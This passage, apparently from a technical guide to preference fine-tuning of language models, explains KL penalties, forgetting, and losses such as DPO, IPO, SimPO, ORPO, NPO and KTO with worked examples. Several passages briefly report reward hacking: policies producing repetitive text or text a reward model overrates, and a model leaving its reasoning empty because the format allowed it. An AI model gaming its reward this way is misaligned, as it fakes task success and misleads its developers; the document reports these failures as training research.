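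Lambert reports that developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty. The open-instruct training code uses a fixed value of 0.05 in the loss, and TRL, a widely used library, has deleted its adaptive controller. A fixed β leaves the final divergence unpredictable, but it removes one component from a system that is already hard to debug.

The developer still has to find a good value for the penalty coefficient. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that values of 0 and 2 both led to poor human ratings, and that the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

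### Healthy and broken KL curves

In a healthy run, the divergence starts at zero, rises as the reward improves and then levels off or fluctuates, as in the OLMo 2 run that Lambert shows. It doesn't have to stay small, and its normal size depends on the task and the length of the responses.

If the measured divergence is well above zero before the first update, the program is treating the policy and the reference differently, perhaps by applying a sampling temperature to only one of them. The true divergence can't be negative, so if the average of k1 stays clearly below zero over many samples, the log-probabilities usually don't match the policy that generated the text. If the divergence stays at exactly zero, the policy may not be learning, or the program may be updating the reference along with the policy.

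Other faults develop later. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger values had been associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The limit came from experience with one kind of task, so it is not a general threshold.

The penalty can also spoil a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an experiment in which PPO with an adaptive controller improved at first, but its reward began to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward, and the updates then mostly moved it back towards the reference policy. PPO without the penalty reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence, but the reward came from the same model that guided the training, so this does not show that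 the unpenalised text was better. Plotting the score and the penalty separately makes it easier to recognise when the penalty is causing the reward to fall.

### Recipes without a penalty

Developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number or running tests. The GLM-5 team dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement", in a passage Lambert quotes. The Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use no reference policy, which also saves the memory and computation needed to run a second copy of the model.

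Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, also left the penalty out because it lowered the reward, even though it made collapses less severe. They report that runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, but they give no figures for the trade-off. They made training more stable in other ways, including larger groups (32 attempts per task) and more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer.

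Training without the penalty did not noticeably damage the tested abilities. The 9-billion-parameter model, as first published, rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics, although it was trained on terminal tasks. Both tests let the model use a terminal, so they show little about unrelated skills such as conversation.

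Removing the penalty does not always work, even with rewards that a program can check. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without it, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The researchers suspected that the collapse was specific to their visual problems. With a β that small, the formula for the best policy allows it to be far from the reference, so the penalty probably only limited extreme changes.

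Checkable rewards can also be unreliable. The visual-spatial model learned to leave its reasoning section empty because the required format allowed it. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses repeated the formatting tags. For the terminal tasks, Ivison and colleagues later used GPT-5.6 Sol to review all 14,601 original tasks, and it rated the tests for 76.4% of them as too weak to establish that a model had completed the task. An AI reviewer can also be wrong, but the figure is high enough to cast doubt on the idea that checking results with a program removes the need for other safeguards.

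### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

These recipes drop the reference but still limit how far the policy may move from the copy that generated the training data, using the same comparison as PPO's clipping. This limit has become more important because the policy and that copy now differ for two reasons.

One is the use of outdated copies of the model to generate responses, because tasks with tools finish at unpredictable times. The other is numerical. Zhang explains that text-generation software and training software can give different probabilities even with identical parameters, because they round numbers differently and run different low-level code.

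These differences compound over a long task. If the two programs' token probabilities differ by 1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token response differ by a factor of about 21,000. Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. In their runs with Qwen 3.5, the gap between the two programs spiked often and sharply until they computed the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic.

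PPO's clipping is a poor tool for this problem because a ratio overstates changes to rare tokens:

| Token | Old copy | Current policy | Ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.002 |
| Common | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

A range of 0.8 to 1.2 flags the rare token, whose change hardly affects what the model writes, and accepts the common one. Ivison and colleagues used divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which uses the change in probability instead. With their threshold of 0.1, DPPO accepts the rare token and flags the common one. The update then ignores flagged tokens. In their comparison, the training reward collapsed less with DPPO than with GRPO.

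GLM-5 and Kimi also leave out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies, each by its own rule. Zhang, whose penalty uses the generating copy as its reference, fits the log-ratio between the two models by least squares, which avoids multiplying updates by extreme ratios. These methods, like PPO's clipping, don't limit how far the model moves in total over a run.

### Forgetting without a penalty

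Training without the reference policy may cause a model to lose skills it already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and dozens with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

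They then compared models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced it, most sharply after training on mathematics. Lambert cites a similar contrast from Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to navigate streets by compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on that test from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT cut it to 1.3%.

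The R² of 0.96 between divergence and forgetting comes from a toy experiment, which trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. For the language models, R² was lower but still substantial, at 0.71. Forward KL predicted forgetting best. Reverse KL, which the usual penalty measures, did nearly as well in the toy experiment, at 0.93, whereas measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

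Their explanation is that a model trained on its own responses can only strengthen answers it already gives. Suppose A is wrong and B and C are both right. Many policies never answer A, and all of them earn a perfect reward:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Success rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 100% | 1.20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 100% | 1.61 |

Discarding every A from the reference's answers gives the first policy, which is the closest to the reference of all the perfect policies. SFT on examples that all happen to be C would instead push the model to the last policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward reaches the closest perfect policy. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this. In the example, a step of size 1 raises the ratio of B to C from 1.5 to 1.58,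 because B, the more common correct answer, gains more.

Two further tests also suggest that the training data matters. A version of reinforcement learning that only imitated the model's own successful answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' good and bad answers caused about as much as SFT. In the toy experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from how close the training answers are to the original model's own, and SFT could gain some of it with carefully chosen data.

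The researchers say they don't know why a larger divergence on one task damages others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. They also did not study methods that learn from responses generated by an older copy of the policy. Training recipes for long tasks with tools now use these methods, so the result may apply less well to the models that have most visibly dropped the penalty.

### Why learned reward models are a separate case

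The argument in *RL's Razor* depends on many policies being equally good. A learned reward model usually gives every response a slightly different score, so only the policy that always gives the top-scoring response earns the maximum reward, and no equally good policy is closer to the reference. On-policy training may approach this maximum gradually, but the proof doesn't show that it would stop before reaching it.

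A reward model can be wrong, so a policy may raise its score merely by producing text that the reward model overrates. The penalty is meant to limit this danger, which doesn't arise when the reward is a correct test of the answer. A policy that solves more problems under such a test has improved, however far it has moved from the reference policy. Forgetting is a separate problem, since a policy could keep all its old skills while learning to produce overrated text.

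The limited direct evidence on whether the penalty helps with learned rewards is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues saw higher rewards but less natural text as they let the policy move further from the reference, and InstructGPT's ratings were poor with a coefficient of zero. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the penalty achieved little that stopping training earlier would not have. These results are compatible if InstructGPT's unpenalised runs went on too long. The comparison varied only the coefficient, so it doesn't show how those runs would have scored if OpenAI had stopped them sooner.

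## Training directly on comparisons and rankings

Reinforcement learning needs a reward model, new responses at every step and, for PPO, a critic. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) aims for the same best policy but trains only on the labelled pairs, with a loss very similar to the one used to fit a reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO from the formula for the best policy.

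### Deriving the loss

The earlier derivation already solved that formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

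In the three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C and β = 1, the best policy is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and +0.97. Each is the answer's reward minus log Z(x), which is 1.03. The log-ratios of C and A still differ by 2, so the probability of preferring C to A is still 0.88.

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training and look for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. For one pair, the loss is

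DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the *implicit reward* of a response, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the *margin*. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of the scores.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function equals an implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the reward can be written without it.

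DPO's link to reinforcement learning holds only at the exact optimum, though. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the derivation no longer strictly applies once something else limits training, such as early stopping or weight decay (which shrinks the parameters towards zero). Real runs nearly always have such a limit, so DPO and reinforcement learning can produce different policies from the same labels and the same β.

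### What one update does

The gradient of the loss has three factors:

gradient = −β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training moves against the gradient, so the factor in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor is the current probability of the wrong choice under the implicit rewards, so badly misordered pairs get the largest updates, as they do when fitting a reward model. β scales the whole update.

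Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen response about 7 times as often as the reference does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as often. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. The update weight is βσ(−0.5) = 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038.

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Update weight |
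|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.062 |
| +8 | −12 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.012 |

The first row is the start of training. In the third row, both responses are less probable than under the reference, yet the loss is the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference. The loss therefore does not reveal likelihood displacement, in which training makes the chosen responses less probable.

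The last row shows how much movement a small β permits. To predict a label with 88% confidence at β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 20 nats, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by nearly 500 million. At β = 1, a gap of 2 nats is enough, and it multiplies the odds by only 7.4. In long responses, small changes per token can produce the larger gap. If each response has 200 tokens, raising the chosen response's log-probability by 0.05 nats per token and lowering the rejected one's by the same amount adds up to 20 nats.

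The σ factor matters a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, called unlikelihood, that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this factor. A log-probability can fall without limit, so the loss has no lower bound and its updates never shrink. A model trained with it on a summarisation task wrote "when" over and over.

DPO also differs from SFT in how it affects answers that aren't in the label. If the probabilities of A, B and C come from adjustable scores, one DPO step of size 1 at β = 1 on the label "C over A" changes them from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.33, 0.32, 0.35). SFT on C gave (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). DPO changes only the scores of C and A, so B gains slightly when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. SFT lowers B's probability as well as A's.

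### Running DPO

A basic run has four steps:

1. Take the SFT model as the reference and start the policy as a copy of it.
2. Run the reference once over every chosen and rejected response and store each total log-probability.
3. For each batch of pairs, compute the policy's log-probabilities for both responses, subtract the stored values, and update the policy on the DPO loss.
4. Record the margin and the two log-ratios separately, and test samples from the policy at intervals.

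If the labelled responses came from a model that the developer does not have, the reference policy may rarely produce similar responses. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with a public dialogue dataset, so they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used that model as the reference.

Storing the reference's log-probabilities takes very little space. That dataset has 170,000 pairs, so it needs 340,000 numbers, or about 1.4 megabytes, and training no longer needs the reference model in memory. This works only for a fixed dataset, because the reference has to process every new response the policy generates during training.

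Before the first update, both log-ratios should be zero and the loss should be 0.69. Any other value usually means that the stored log-probabilities were computed with a different prompt format, length limit or numerical precision.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation, with 64 pairs per batch. The learning rate rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps and then stayed there. For video captions, Blume and colleagues used the same learning rate with β = 0.3. Halving β has little effect on the size of the first updates, even though it halves the initial gradients, because common optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam rescale the gradients. In practice, β mainly determines how far apart the log-ratios can move before the updates fade.

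Recording the log-ratios separately helps distinguish the two rows in the table that have the same loss. A rising margin may mean that chosen responses are becoming more probable, or only that rejected responses are losing probability faster than chosen ones. Blume and colleagues found that their models lost the ability to generate text unless they added a next-token-prediction loss with a weight of 0.1.

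None of these log-ratios measures the KL divergence from the reference, because they are computed on responses in the dataset rather than on responses sampled from the policy. A developer still has to sample from the policy to measure how far it has moved.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they could measure the true reward. A GPT-2 model, already fine-tuned on film reviews, continued the opening words of a review and aimed for a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and made all six pairs from each set. In every pair, the chosen continuation was the one a sentiment classifier rated more positive. They then ran several methods at different penalty strengths, 22 runs in all, and measured reward and divergence every 100 steps.

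DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores instead of a fitted reward model. Perfect optimisation of the true reward could not do worse than a method trained only on labels, so this result is better evidence of how well PPO was working than of the quality of DPO's implicit reward. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that their PPO policies did not reach the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence.

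The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The preference labels came from people who had compared summaries by a similar model. When the trained models always output the most probable next token, GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. PPO's win rate fell sharply when the sampling was more random, while DPO's fell less.

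People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, a modest advantage. The judgements were noisy, since two people agreed on only 65% of these comparisons. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concise summaries, but only 47% of the time when it asked which summary covered the main points better. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because GPT-4's choices then matched people's more closely.

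They also gave both summarisers news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. In a third experiment, on dialogue, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 responses. That experiment had no useful PPO comparison because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the pretrained base model.

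These 2023 experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could match PPO as people then ran it, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They are too old and too small to settle how DPO compares with reinforcement learning today.

### Extending DPO to rankings

The same substitution works in the Plackett–Luce model. Let s₁ be the implicit reward of the top-ranked response, s₂ that of the next one and so on down to s_K. The loss for the ranking is

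loss = −Σ log [exp(sₖ) / (exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(s_K))]

where the sum runs over the positions k in the ranking. Each fraction compares responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels again. With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

For the ranking C, B, A, all six orders are equally probable at the start, and the loss is log 6, or 1.79. The first update pushes on the implicit rewards as follows:

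| Loss | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Three separate pairs | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

When three answers with equal scores are ranked C, B, A and the ranking is split into pairs, B's win over A and its loss to C have opposite effects on B's score and cancel. They don't cancel in the Plackett–Luce loss, which treats the ranking as a series of choices. B first loses a choice among all three answers, where its chance was a third, and then wins a choice between itself and A, where its chance was a half.

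Few studies test whether training on whole rankings improves on splitting them into pairs. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) come closest in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained with either DPO on pairs or the Plackett–Luce loss for the same number of steps. They then ranked responses by the trained policy's average log-probability per token and measured the Spearman correlation between this order and the reward model's. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

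The Plackett–Luce loss raised the correlation from 0.100 to 0.113 on one model, from 0.042 to 0.047 on another and from 0.448 to 0.453 on a third. The gains are small, much as the theory for reward models would predict. Comparing the losses after equal numbers of training steps may also favour the ranked loss, since a ranking of five covers more responses than a pair. A policy that ranks existing responses more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones.

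Blume and colleagues compared the Plackett–Luce loss with a *hinge loss* over all pairs in a ranking. The hinge loss is zero for a pair as soon as the better caption has the higher log-probability, so it doesn't widen the gap after that. Across two models and four measures of caption quality, Plackett–Luce scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one. No difference exceeded 0.12 on a ten-point scale. The hinge loss also left out the reference policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using pairs.

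Haldar and colleagues obtained larger gains by changing the loss in another way. Their method, *f*-RPO, treats a set of rankings as two overlapping collections of responses, one weighted towards high ranks and the other towards low ranks, and trains the implicit reward to tell the two apart. The *f* refers to f-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. In the version based on total variation, another member of the family, the loss for our ranking is

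½ × [−0.67 σ(s_C) − 0.11 σ(s_B) + 0.78 σ(s_A)]

The function σ flattens at both ends, so a response whose implicit reward is already very high or very low has little effect on the update. On the first of the three models, this version reached a correlation of 0.149, compared with 0.113 for Plackett–Luce. In a separate test on four models, its win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, ranged from 55% to 95%, compared with 49% to 69% for Plackett–Luce. Since both methods use full rankings, the shape of the loss seems to matter more here than the choice between rankings and pairs.

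#### Ties and partial orders

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets three right. Plackett–Luce requires an order among the three correct attempts, although the only evidence is that they are all correct. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, replace the ranking with a graph that has an arrow from each response to every response that is strictly worse. Their loss for response i is

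lossᵢ = −sᵢ + log [exp(sᵢ) + Σ exp(sⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the worse responses j. Each correct attempt therefore competes with the five wrong ones but not with the other correct ones. With two responses, this is DPO once more.

They tested the method on 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, with eight attempts per problem. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and APPS tests programs by running them.

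| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best attempt against worst | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| Plackett–Luce (a method called PRO) | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| Graph loss | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |

Using the full order with Plackett–Luce hardly helped, but removing the invented distinctions helped considerably. The DPO runs used only one pair from each set of eight, so the table does not show how DPO would do with every valid pair. Some of the graph method's lead may also come from other parts of the recipe. With only two attempts per problem, the graph loss is the same as DPO's, yet the graph version scored 88.78% on GSM8K, above the 87.05% in the table. The graph runs included an additional KL penalty that faded to zero during training.

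#### Matching a distribution

Another approach replaces the order with a target probability for each response. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, exponentiate and rescale the implicit rewards of all the responses to get probabilities, and train the model so that these match the targets. The targets can combine several criteria, with a weight on each. If labellers favour C for helpfulness and B for honesty, the weights set the balance between the two.

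The method's average score across six multiple-choice tests was 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's for all four models tested. But it also used more responses per prompt and richer labels than DPO, so the listwise loss may not account for the whole gain.

Target probabilities also limit how far apart training pushes the implicit rewards. If the target is 0.6 for C, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for A, the loss is lowest when C's implicit reward is log 6, or 1.79, above A's, and a wider gap increases the loss. Ordinary DPO has no such limit when all the labels for a pair mark the same response as preferred.

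### When one answer always wins

The best-known theoretical objection to DPO concerns these unanimous pairs. Azar and colleagues raised it in the paper that introduced *identity preference optimization* (IPO), a method Hu and colleagues also analyse. If everybody prefers C to A, no finite difference in reward fits the labels perfectly, so the DPO loss keeps falling toward zero as the margin grows, and in the limit the policy never gives A. This limit is the same at β = 0.1 and β = 5, so a larger β slows the policy down but no longer determines where it ends up.

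Unanimous pairs are common because many datasets have only one label per pair. The recorded preference in these datasets is always 100% to 0%, even if a second labeller would have disagreed.

With a separate reward model, the gap between two responses' scores stops growing when the developer finishes fitting the scores and starts training the policy. If C scores 5 more than A and β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of C against A by about 148. DPO fits the reward and the policy in the same run, so the gap can keep growing throughout training, and there is no fixed gap to limit how far the policy moves from the reference.

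IPO replaces the unbounded reward with a bounded one, namely the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from the reference policy. This lies between 0 and 1. Under the best policy, the log-ratios of two responses differ by the difference in their rewards divided by β, which can never exceed 1/β. Azar and colleagues showed that a developer can aim for this policy without estimating the reward, by minimising a squared error on the labelled pairs:

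IPO loss = (log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the difference in log-ratios is 5. The earlier pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, has exactly this difference, so its IPO loss is zero and it causes no update. DPO would still push the log-ratios apart, with a weight of 0.038. If the difference grew to 7, IPO would push it back toward 5.

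Disagreement lowers the target automatically. If 88% of labels favour C and 12% favour A, the first group sets a target of +5 and the second a target of −5, which average to 3.8. For a prompt with only these two answers and β = 0.1, the two losses lead to the following differences:

| Share preferring C to A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
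| 100% | No limit | 5 |

The table also shows that, at the same β, IPO keeps the policy much closer to the reference than the other method does, even when labellers disagree. A developer should therefore not copy a value of β from one method to the other.

A developer can get a finite margin from DPO too, by treating each label as correct with a probability below 1. If that probability is 90%, the loss for a pair whose labels all agree is lowest at a margin of 2.2, which is a difference of 22 between the log-ratios when β = 0.1.

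It is less clear how much harm unanimous labels do in practice. The sentiment classifier in Rafailov and colleagues' first experiment never contradicted itself, so all its labels were unanimous, yet DPO still gave the best trade-off between reward and divergence. All responses share the model's parameters, so an update that widens one gap may narrow another, and training normally ends long before any probability reaches zero. With unanimous labels, β doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the policy moves, but an ordinary DPO run won't necessarily collapse.

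IPO and DPO also share a weakness. Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that a loss of this general type cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference matches people's preferences badly without also changing it on prompts where the match is already perfect. Suppose 88% of people prefer C to A, and the reference already gives C 88% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy gives C 98% of the time under DPO and 92% under IPO. This change makes the policy worse if the other 12% of people legitimately prefer A, but better if they were mistaken. Hu and colleagues propose a loss that leaves the policy unchanged on prompts where the match is already perfect, and check its properties in simulations.

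### Removing the reference policy

Some direct methods drop the reference. Simply deleting π_ref from the DPO loss would leave a comparison of the two responses' raw log-probabilities, which depend heavily on length. A response of 200 tokens at −1.0 nats each has a total of −200, while one of 100 tokens at −1.2 has a total of −120. The shorter response is far more probable as a whole, although each of its tokens is less probable. In DPO, the reference's log-probability falls with length in much the same way, so subtracting it removes most of the effect.

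SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses the average log-probability per token instead:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × average log π(chosen) − β × average log π(rejected) − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin. Here β only scales the scores and does not penalise divergence from a reference policy. If the chosen response is the shorter one above, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression in brackets is 2 × (−1.2 + 1.0) − 1 = −1.4, and the loss is 1.62.

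This also changes what the loss rewards. DPO starts every pair at a margin of zero and rewards movement away from the reference, so training can fit the label by raising C's probability relative to A's, even if C remains less probable than A. SimPO compares the probabilities directly, and its loss stays high until the chosen response is more probable per token than the rejected one. Pairs that the starting model already orders correctly therefore receive smaller updates from the beginning.

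ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, adds a comparison to SFT. Their pilot had found that fine-tuning on preferred replies made rejected replies more probable too, and the extra term is meant to separate the two:

ORPO loss = SFT loss(chosen) − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

Here the odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and λ weights the comparison. For the same two responses, p is 0.30 for the chosen one and 0.37 for the rejected one, which gives log-odds of −0.84 and −0.54. With λ = 0.1, the comparison adds 0.09 to an SFT loss of 1.2 per token. Most of the loss therefore comes from imitating the chosen response, which also keeps that response's probability from falling.

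SimPO and ORPO both save the memory that a reference model would occupy, which is about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. With a fixed dataset, DPO can avoid most of this memory use by computing and storing the reference model's log-probabilities before training, in which case SimPO saves only one pass over the data. ORPO can save more because it combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. The savings are larger when the policy generates new responses as it trains, because log-probabilities stored in advance don't cover those responses.

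These methods do without any measure of distance from the starting model. SimPO's margin and ORPO's imitation term restrain the updates on the labelled responses, but neither method's loss changes if the policy drifts on other responses. The rest of the restraint has to come from a low learning rate and a short training run.

Sun and colleagues give a recent comparison of SimPO with DPO, using the average of their six multiple-choice tests:

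| Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 43.69% | 43.65% |
| Qwen 1.8B Chat | 36.84% | 36.83% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.44% | 59.23% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 60.52% | 60.29% |

DPO and SimPO performed almost equally well. SimPO's lead on Llama 3 8B comes mostly from a test of 273 questions about what pronouns refer to, on which it got about 14 more right, while DPO did better on science questions. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning that the models largely had before preference training. They include no open-ended writing, where a policy trained without a reference would be most likely to drift into repetitive or unnatural text. The comparison also did not include ORPO. For a developer with a fixed dataset, these results give little reason to prefer either DPO or SimPO for accuracy, and their computing requirements also differ little if the reference's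 log-probabilities are stored.

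## Training on desirable and undesirable labels

DPO and similar methods learn from the difference between two responses to the same prompt. A binary label comes with only one response, so the loss must use something else to set how much training raises the probability of a desirable response or lowers that of an undesirable one.

### Why lowering bad responses needs a limit

The simplest rule uses the SFT loss for desirable responses and reverses its sign for undesirable ones. The reversed loss has no lower limit, a flaw it shares with the unlikelihood loss that Rafailov and colleagues tried. Suppose a user marks answer A undesirable, and the probabilities of A, B and C again come from three adjustable scores. A gradient step of size 1 lowers A's score by one minus A's probability, which is 0.5 at the start but 0.999 once A's probability has fallen to 0.001. Training therefore makes the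 largest score changes for answers that the model has almost stopped giving. In a real network, those updates also change parameters that good answers depend on.

When training lowers an answer's probability, most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most probable. For example, if a user marks C undesirable, one training step changes the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.62, 0.31, 0.07). A gains the most, even if the user would have liked A less than C. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this effect in simple classifiers and finds it most extreme when the penalised answer was already improbable.

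Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured the damage in a language model while studying unlearning, which tries to remove particular training data from a model. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B chat model on invented biographies of 200 authors, then tried to make it forget some of them by lowering the probability of the correct answers. When they targeted 1% of the authors, forgetting was most successful after six updates and then rapidly got worse. When they targeted 5%, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

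Their solution, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the chosen response:

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

The updates now shrink as the response becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, the weight on an update falls from 1 at the start to 0.24 when the log-ratio reaches −20 and 0.01 when it reaches −50. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the distance the parameters move grows linearly with the number of updates under the unlimited loss, but only logarithmically under NPO.

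When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data passed the forgetting test while keeping most of the model's general ability. KTO was among the methods that failed. This is weak evidence about how KTO would do on chat, because removing facts is a different task from improving answers.

### The KTO loss

KTO uses both kinds of label. For each response, the program computes the log-ratio ℓ = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] and turns it into a value:

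value of a desirable response = λ_D × σ(β(ℓ − z₀))

value of an undesirable response = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − ℓ))

The loss is the class weight (λ_D or λ_U) minus the value, averaged over the batch. Both weights are normally 1. The *reference point* z₀ is the log-ratio at which a response counts as neither a gain nor a loss, and β sets how quickly the value levels off on either side of it.

Suppose β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0.5. A desirable response with a log-ratio of +2 has a value of σ(0.15) = 0.54, so its loss is 0.46. An undesirable response with a log-ratio of −3 has a value of σ(0.35) = 0.59 and a loss of 0.41. Both probabilities have moved in the right direction, but the values are still far from 1. The desirable response would need a log-ratio of about 22.5 to reach a value of 0.9.

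The direction of an update depends only on the label. Desirable responses always go up and undesirable ones always go down, so KTO never pushes a labelled response back towards its reference probability, as IPO does when a gap exceeds its target. What limits the movement is the size of the updates:

update weight = λ × β × σ(β(ℓ − z₀)) × [1 − σ(β(ℓ − z₀))]

The table gives this weight for a desirable response with β = 0.1, next to DPO's weight for a pair whose log-ratios differ by the same amount.

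| Log-ratio minus z₀ (KTO), or chosen minus rejected (DPO) | KTO value | KTO update weight | DPO update weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.100 |
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| +20 | 0.88 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| +60 | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

DPO and KTO both stop updating the policy on an example once the policy has learned it thoroughly. When the policy gets an example badly wrong, DPO makes its largest updates, while KTO makes almost none.

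KTO ignores a "desirable" response if training on thousands of other examples has made it far less probable. This can help when labels contain mistakes, since the response may be mislabeled. But it may also be a good response that is hard for the model to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of ignoring such responses and suggest reducing it with a lower β and more passes over the data.

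KTO also has no protection against mislabelled responses at the start of training. Every log-ratio is zero before the first update, so a mislabelled response has the same weight as any other. Its weight can become negligible only after other examples have moved the policy in the direction opposite to its label.

### The source in prospect theory

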